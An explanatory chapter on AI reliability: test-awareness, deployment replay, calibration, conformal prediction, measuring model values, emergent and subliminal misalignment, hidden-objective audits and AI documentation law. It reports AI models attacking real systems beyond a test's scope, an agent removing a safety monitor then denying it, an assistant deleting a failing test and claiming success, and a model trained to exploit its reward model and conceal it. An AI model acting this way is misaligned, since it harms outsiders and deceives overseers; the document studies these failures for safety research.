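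This is good evidence against the simple explanation. The researchers added statements in growing numbers instead of one at a time, so if the attacks had stopped, they could not have identified which statement stopped them. This matters less here because even 16 statements together made no difference. A more serious problem is that the added statements appeared alongside older ones that contradicted them, so the model may have given the new ones less weight.

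The replay does not show what did drive the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaging in "motivated reasoning", because its errors all favoured carrying on. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file meant for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. They suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, but call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

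Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A developer who had only asked these models about such cases would have wrongly documented their judgement as sound.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. A smaller number of runs could have missed these actions. At that rate, three runs would include none 49% of the time, and ten runs would include none about 10% of the time.

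Investigators can also search existing records for similar cases, but they may miss some if the search leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents where Claude models had broken into real systems. That search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

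### When a test looks like a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for GPT-5.5 and for three newer Claude models.

These figures may overstate how much safer the newer Claude models are. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often and may have held back because they recognised the test. Astra's 32%, by contrast, may be higher than its rate would be on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

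Resemblance to a test is also an input factor. Tests often have a recognisable format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py", and a network can learn to respond to that format just as it can to a hospital tag. Training gives it the opportunity, because tasks graded by a program look more like tests than like ordinary conversations. A model that behaves carefully only on such tasks gets the same reward as one that behaves carefully everywhere. This can happen without any intention to deceive and without any mention of the test in the model's reasoning.

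A model can behave differently in tests than in real use even if it never recognises that it is being tested. Testers tend to choose difficult or extreme prompts, and a test may lack the long conversations and faulty tools that occur in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

Building tests from actual use can make them more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind to forecast its rate after release, then compared the forecast with the measured rate.

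When asked to classify records of its own behaviour, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to 5.38%.

The forecasts usually fell within a factor of two to five of the rates observed in use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts. However, for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had barely changed, so the method is mainly useful when behaviour changes.

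The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the replay software and the live product seem to have been the main cause. The researchers estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

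Replaying old conversations will usually miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Even if none of the 1 million shows a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3 per million, or 300 failures a day for a service with 100 million conversations a day. Old conversations also provide little evidence about uses that first become possible with a new model.

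Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private data. A developer therefore has better evidence than anyone else about failures in use, and can decide whether to publish that evidence.

### Confidence as a warning

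Testing cannot cover every condition, so a system should ideally warn users when a particular output may be wrong. The simplest warning is a low confidence score. To be useful, confidence scores must be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

A benchmark by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), *ConfidenceBench*, uses two common measures. In the first, p is the stated confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

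Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The second sorts answers into bands by confidence, for example 80% to 90%:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who guesses on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence averages a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench did worse than that. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest.

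Newer models are not reliably calibrated either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions that required them to find evidence that was either easy to spot or buried in other material. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in almost every answer but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to spot and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

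Sending doubtful answers to a person would therefore have helped little with Sol's errors. On the questions with buried evidence, Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 60% or more, and 26 of them were wrong. Sending every answer below 90% confidence to a person would have caught only 4 of those 26.

Calibration also depends on the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the earlier GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.12 on proof tasks overall, but only 0.008 on its most confident answers. Gemini 3.1 had an error of 0.12 on its most confident answers, so its high confidence was a much less reliable sign that an answer was correct.

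A score can be useful for ranking even if its values are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it would have at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the estimates had an AUC of 0.714, which means that when a problem the model settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but even estimates that are all far too high can have a high AUC.

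Good average calibration, like good average accuracy, can hide a group of inputs on which a system fails. Suppose a system states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 films. It is right on 855 of 900 ordinary films but only 45 of 100 films from a portable scanner, which is worse than a coin toss. Because it is right on 90% of the films overall, it looks perfectly calibrated. Calibration may also fail on new kinds of input, as D'Amour and colleagues found with the unfamiliar retina camera.

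### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A network can become more confident as its inputs become less like its training data. For example, a single neuron might turn an input x into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If all its training inputs lay between −2 and 2, its output on them was at most about 0.88. For an input of 20, far outside that range, it outputs more than 0.99999999.

Developers therefore often add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. A common design records the network's activations for the training inputs, then measures the distance from a new input's activations to the nearest recorded ones. The developer sets a cut-off so that the detector flags, say, 5% of familiar inputs, then checks how many unfamiliar ones it catches.

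Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs can produce mostly false alarms when such inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 daily films come from a new scanner. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises about 59 alarms, only 9 of which are for films from the new scanner. Even those 9 alarms do not mean the network's outputs are wrong, since it may handle the new scanner's films well.

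Detectors that monitor a network's activations can also miss failures, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms. They are better at detecting a new scanner than a shortcut, because activations may look normal if the network has learned to ignore the property that changed. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest tube may resemble thousands of ordinary X-rays, and a network that relies on the tube could miss the collapse without triggering an alarm.

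Once a system has a usable warning, it can abstain, which means passing the case to a person instead of answering. The right cut-off depends on costs. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a human review, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20, which means a confidence above 95%. This rule fails if the model is overconfident. Suppose answers given with 98% confidence are right only 82% of the time. They pass the cut-off, but each costs as much on average as 3.6 reviews.

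Training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions, according to an earlier benchmark that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite. The number of refusals is also a poor measure of caution. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals were on questions about exact words in books, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any network, including a badly calibrated one. The developer needs n examples with known answers that played no part in training, and proceeds as follows:

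1. For each example, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A high score means the network did badly.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, output every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

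The guarantee is then

probability that the set contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α

If the new example comes from the same source as the n old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the lowest k is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 99 old examples and α = 10%, k is 90 and the guarantee is 90%. The guarantee also holds for a poor network, but the sets it produces are large, so a set that lists every possible diagnosis is a kind of warning.

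The guarantee of conformal prediction depends on the new example coming from the same source as the examples used to set the cut-off. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, as the invented case of the metal tag shows. In that case, the tag indicated the right answer for 95% of films and the lungs for 90%. Suppose the developer applies conformal prediction with a 90% target to 1,000 further films from the same two hospitals. The cut-off is a probability of 68%, so every set contains only the answer that the tag suggests. On films from those hospitals, 95% of the sets are right, which is better than the target. At a hospital that uses no tags, every set contains only "healthy", so if half the patients have pneumonia, half of the sets are wrong.

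A system can still meet its target when the guarantee no longer holds. With a 95% target, the sets for untagged films with cloudy lungs would contain both answers, and 95% of all sets at the new hospital would still include the right answer. But this would be luck, and the developer could not have known it without films from that hospital.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so it can hold overall even when results are much worse for a small group of inputs. A developer who knows which group is affected can calculate a separate cut-off for it, given enough examples. A developer who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can reweight the old examples to match. Both methods require someone to have identified the relevant condition first.

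A hospital can check the guarantee against its own patients. At the hospital without tags, about 10 of the first 20 confirmed diagnoses would fall outside their prediction sets, when a 90% target allows 2 on average. The hospital doesn't have to know what went wrong to run this check, but by the time it has 20 confirmed diagnoses, the system has already been wrong about roughly 10 patients.

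## Why learned values are hard to list

A language model's values are the priorities that determine what it does when its instructions leave room for choice or two aims conflict. A hospital can eventually check a system's diagnoses against confirmed ones, but nobody has a confirmed list of a model's values to check against. Developers publish lists of values, and models write such lists when asked, but neither kind of list is a measurement of what a model does.

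### Written, stated and embedded values

Suppose a developer specifies that its coding assistant must be honest, and the assistant lists honesty first when a user asks about its values. Then a test keeps failing, and the assistant deletes it and reports success. Honesty is an intended value, because the developer specified it, and a stated value, because the assistant lists it. But the assistant's behaviour shows a different priority, appearing to have finished the task. Priorities that show in behaviour are embedded values, whether or not the developer intended them.

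OpenAI's Model Spec lists the values the company intends its models to have. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The revised text has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

A document that sets out a model's intended values can affect the model's weights only through the examples, ratings and instructions that people derive from it. If raters prefer confident reports of success, training will favour those reports, even if the document requires honesty. Revising the document does not change the weights of models already in use. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and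 is testing new training methods to teach the values. A week before the revision, the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Even if a model followed the Spec perfectly, five values would not be enough to predict its behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the values often conflict, so the document is really about trade-offs. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. In one passage, a user might later regret sending an angry email, and OpenAI wants the model to raise that possibility when appropriate, without treating its own prediction as the user's decision. Only observation can establish how often a trained model raises it, and how insistently.

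Asking the model can't confirm its values either, because its description of them is another output, like its explanation of a loan refusal. In the replays of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking incident, several models attacked people in situations where they described an attack as harmful.

### Counting values in real conversations

Researchers can study a model's learned values by collecting them from ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 user conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each reply. For example, if a user complained about a role at work that didn't suit them and the reply suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

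This produced 3,307 distinct values. A clustering program, with some manual editing of the names, sorted them into 266 groups, then 26, then 5: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. The number of values a model has therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides them. These were the most common:

| Value | Share of the conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
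| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations, or about 120. Many were typical of particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. A short list would leave out most of these values, although they may matter most to someone who uses the model for one purpose. The rare values also included "dominance" and "amorality", which helped the researchers find conversations in which users might have bypassed the model's safeguards.

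Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels describe the text, but not that a value caused the reply. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully determine underlying values from conversations. They also warn that a Claude model may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's replies because its own training emphasised helpfulness.

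A bigger problem for anyone documenting a model is that a value's frequency doesn't establish its priority. Helpfulness appears in 23.4% of conversations, but that doesn't show what the model sacrifices when helpfulness and honesty conflict. Conflicts are more informative, but they were uncommon. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content. It also stated its values more openly when it resisted. In supportive conversations, it often repeated a value the user had expressed (20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted). Some of the values the method records may therefore come from the user, and the same model might show different values to different people.

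### Inferring priorities from forced choices

Researchers can create conflicts deliberately by making a model choose between two outcomes, many times over. They then look for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. In a simple version,

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two outcomes. If a model picks A over B 73% of the time, u_A − u_B is 1. If it also picks B over C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that it will pick A over C 88% of the time. Choices that match such predictions suggest a consistent ranking.

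In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied a similar model to the choices language models made between hundreds of outcomes. They found that larger language models chose more consistently, and that some models' choices implied different values for human lives in different countries. No developer had written down these differences, so a list of intended values would not have revealed them.

The main objection is that these choices shift with the wording. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers to a political questionnaire changed when the questions were paraphrased, when the prompt forced a choice in a different way, and when the models could answer freely. Huang and colleagues add that fixed tests of this kind often have no established connection to real use.

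Asking each question in both orders only partly corrects for the effect of option order. Suppose a model's utility for A is 1 higher than for B, but whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2. The model picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average of 61% implies a utility difference of 0.45, so averaging has preserved the direction of the preference but cut its size by more than half. An "exchange rate" between two outcomes depends on that size, so it is much less trustworthy than the ranking. There is also no neutral set of phrasings to average over, since "save 10 people" and "let 10 people die" describe related choices that could produce different answers.

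Consistent answers within one format are still evidence of what the model chooses in that format, because random answers would not be consistent. Finding out whether the model makes the same choices when it acts as an agent with tools requires a separate test.

### Emergent misalignment

Two results from 2025 show why inferring a model's values from its training data can fail. Developers might try this if the weights are unreadable and the model's behaviour varies with the situation.

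Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

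In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security class, and the broad effect disappeared. Someone who inspected only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

Researchers have also found the effect with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty benchmark fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's activations towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model. One version of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned. A document that reported only the honesty score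 would have made the fine-tuned, steered model look better than the original.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tested human-written data. They took chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site and trained one model on the most upvoted answers and another on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but both sets caused some. A developer screening the data for bad advice would have had little reason to reject the upvoted answers.

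That result also complicates the explanation, because any further training can weaken the safety behaviour a model learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that this forgetting is hard to separate from what the model learns from the new data. Forgetting fits the upvoted answers better than it fits the security-class control, because the code was the same in both versions of the control.

The effect also varies by question, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 in one set of results (higher is better). The questions from the original experiment, in their original format, almost always produced the most misalignment, so they probably overstate how misaligned a fine-tuned model is on average. Zhang and colleagues also used 320 questions about harm from an existing benchmark, and they had language models write 1,414 ordinary user questions for more statistical power.

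They also tried to predict which questions the fine-tuned model would do badly on. The model's activations on each question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. However, fitting the prediction required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, which limits its use to a developer. They also tried changing how the learning rate varied during training, but in their main experiment on this, no schedule taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less broad harm.

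### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader can see the insecure code or bad advice in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the data seemed to contain nothing relevant. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed everything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made a student give misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time. This effect, called subliminal learning, generally did not occur when teacher and student came from different original models.

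A made-up network with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output on number tasks is w₁ + 0.5w₂, and its liking for owls is w₂. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. The teacher has since moved to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so its output on number tasks is 1.5. The student trains only to reproduce that 1.5. Each step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so w₂ moves half as far as w₁. Training ends at w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.6, and the student has acquired more than half of the teacher's liking for owls. A student that started at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 would already output 1.5, so it would learn nothing and keep its dislike of owls.

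Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined the kind of fine-tuning involved. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, r is their width (the rank), and α sets the size of the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA with rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The researchers generated 10,000 examples for each dataset and tested each student on 50 prompts, running each prompt 100 times. The effect was usually strongest at intermediate ranks, such as rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer never occurred for dolphins, and the model Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

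The two-weight example suggests one possible reason full training removes the effect. If the network had 100 weights like w₁ that affect only the numbers, the student could match the output mostly by changing those, and w₂ would rise by less than 0.01.

The system prompt, the text that precedes the user's message, mattered just as much. The table shows how often a student model based on Qwen mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. The researchers report a rate of 8.9% before training.

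| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Most of the effect appeared only when the test prompt matched the training prompt. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of it by switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen".

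These results weaken the case for subliminal learning as a common way for traits to spread, but the title's general claim goes further than the evidence. The main experiments used two small open models, while the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies to them. Emergent misalignment does not seem to depend on LoRA in this way, since other researchers have produced it by training all the weights.

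This dependence on context makes a model's values harder to test. An auditor who tested the first model in the table with an empty prompt would have found almost nothing, while users with the default prompt would have seen it mention wolves half the time.

### An audit with a planted answer

Auditors can look for unintended values directly, but if they find none, they may have missed them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then tested whether auditors could find it.

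The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its objective was to get high scores from its reward model by exploiting that model's errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted it in two stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, the study had found 52 biases common to all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
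2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The other five biases served as a test. The model acted on these too, although nobody had trained it to. This suggests it had learned the general aim of exploiting the scorer's errors, not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then had three days to investigate. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a member of the public could, and failed. The successful teams examined features inside the network, searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could have been due to less skill or bad luck, but later experiments with AI auditors also suggest that access matters.

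Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agests* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate how well the agents would do on unfamiliar models, because Anthropic had used this game while developing them. Searching the training data and examining the network's internals were the most useful tools.

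A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features, helped the agents only if its training data included the invented documents. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the same model with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, and trained them only on general data. Anthropic reports that agents with this tool but no access to the model's training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools.

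In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of its activations. Some of these referred to known biases of reward models. That is impressive, because the model had learned to conceal this connection. But the method has several limits:

- The tool began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained some of what the model had learned from the invented documents.
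- When the researchers read activations from a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. An auditor would not know in advance which layer to read.
- The tool helped agents explain the odd habits, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.
- The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the network. The change seems reasonable, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

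The 2026 rates also can't be compared directly with the 13% from 2025, because the agents and their software were different.

Access to more training data did not always help the agents. Those that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could also search data from later stages. The agents with wider access seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, and they looked mainly there. An auditor who has the right records can therefore still fail if they have the wrong idea about where values come from.

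Audits work better when a model does not hide its behavior. In January 2026, Anthropic tested its standard pre-release audit on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an AI agent identified all three of these models and did not flag two harmless ones. Because the test covered only five models, the audit could still miss up to 63% of such saboteur models and wrongly flag up to 78% of harmless ones, at 95% confidence.

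### What a developer can responsibly claim

A developer can state with confidence which values it wrote down and how it tried to train them. It can also report measured behaviour, such as how often a model misreported a failed test in 5,000 coding tasks. Such a figure applies to one version of the model under the conditions of the measurement, including the system prompt. The developer has to measure again after fine-tuning the model, even on data that look harmless.

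The claim that a model has no hidden objectives is much harder to support. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before an audit that would find one 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. With a detection rate of 42%, it falls to 6.1%. Both detection rates come from one artificial model, and a real objective could be easier or harder to find. Readers can therefore conclude little from a clean audit unless the developer also reports what access the auditors had and how often the same method finds planted objectives.

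Another reason a complete list of values is out of reach is that the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of values. For example, 26 groups of values form 325 pairs, and which value prevails in each pair can change with the task, the user and the wording. A developer can instead test the conflicts that matter most for the intended use, such as finishing a task against reporting a failure, and publish how often each value prevails. It can also say which conflicts it has not tested, even when they involve a value at the top of its published list.

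## What laws and model documents ask for, and what developers supply

Once a developer has measured how often its model misreports a failed test, the model's users need to be able to find the figure. In 2018, when most trained models came with little or no information about where they might go wrong, researchers proposed standard documents for such results. Companies now publish far more, and several laws require some of it, but few of the documents name specific conditions under which a model fails.

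### Model cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were responding to commercial systems, for uses such as face detection and criminal justice, whose systematic errors were discovered only after they had harmed people. A card describes what the model is for, which uses its developer advises against, and how well it performs, with separate figures for different groups of people, types of equipment (such as cameras) and surroundings. The developer should also explain why it chose those groups and performance measures.

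One of the two sample cards covers a smile detector trained on the CelebA portraits. The detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A buyer can act on this published slice-testing result even though neither the buyer nor the developer knows why the detector fails on older men.

Mitchell and colleagues meant model cards to complement datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed for datasets. A datasheet records who collected the data, how they labelled and processed it, and which uses it suits. To fill one in for the chest X-rays, Zech and colleagues would have had to ask how each hospital stored its films, and they might have learned about the inverted colours before training. But a datasheet can't show which patterns in the data a network will learn to use.

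### A frontier system card

For their most capable models, AI companies publish system cards, long documents that describe a model together with its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer. If Fable fails at such a task, the cause may be a safeguard, so the failure is poor evidence of what the underlying model can do.

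Version 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the model's strengths through individual achievements, such as designing three working electronic devices. The system card reports the model's limits by area of testing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's sections, which include reward hacking in training, impossible tasks, attempts to escape a sealed test environment, honesty, and the model's control over its written reasoning.

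The biology section shows what a reader can learn from such an entry. Each participant used Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

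The card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model, such as citing only loosely relevant work and overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing research. A scientist who reads this knows to check the model's claims of novelty. But the passage as Mowshowitz quotes it gives no error rate, so the scientist can't tell whether the problem is equally bad in every field.

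Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next risk threshold for biology, but he complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have meant that it had. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes an intuitive judgement.

The cards give little information about how Anthropic builds its models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training summary for version 5.2. Zech and colleagues could give their network's exact number of parameters and the source of every film, but had tested its behaviour far less. A reader who wants to anticipate failures needs to know both how a model was built and how it behaved in tests, because knowing the training data helps in choosing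 which conditions to test.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets its most detailed documentation duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit applicants or select job candidates. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules.

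| Provision | Who informs whom | What the information must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, instructions for use | Provider to deployer | Tested accuracy, known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Provider to authorities | General logic, design choices, training data, limits in performance and foreseeable unintended outcomes |
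| Article 53 and Annexes XI and XII, general-purpose models | Provider to authorities on request, and to companies that build on the model | Architecture, number of parameters and training data, with less detail for the companies |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

Article 13 comes closest to requiring providers to disclose a reliability limit. If it applied to the pneumonia classifier, a provider that knew about the drop at the Indiana hospitals would have to report it in the instructions, but would not have to explain which mark on the film caused it. Providers must describe a system's technical means of explaining its output only "where applicable". The article also requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Regulators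 and courts will have to decide how much understanding of a neural network this requires.

Without the word "foreseeable", a provider could avoid reporting a weakness by never testing for it. Article 10 also requires providers to examine the data for possible biases and for gaps that prevent compliance. A provider whose data come from one type of scanner would struggle to argue that a second type was unforeseeable.

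Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a bank that refuses a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output owes the applicant an explanation. The article doesn't expressly require the bank to name the input factors that drove the output, and the bank may have bought the system from a provider that doesn't know them. American credit law is more specific, requiring a lender that uses a scoring system to give reasons based on factors the system actually scored.

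Most of the documentation that the EU AI Act requires for general-purpose models does not reach the public. A company that keeps its parameter count out of its system card must still record it for the authorities. The public receives a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also document their evaluation results and "the methodology on the identification of limitations". This includes how a developer looked for failures as well as what it found, which would help a reader judge an evaluation that found none.

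The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Safety frameworks in California and New York

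California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that gives its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and summaries of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold, also requires a published framework, and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

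Neither law requires a developer to explain why a model fails or which inputs drive its outputs. An incident report under SB 53 must include a short, plain description of what happened. SB 53 also covers only extreme harm, and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A language model that gives worse loan advice to applicants of one nationality would fall well outside that definition.

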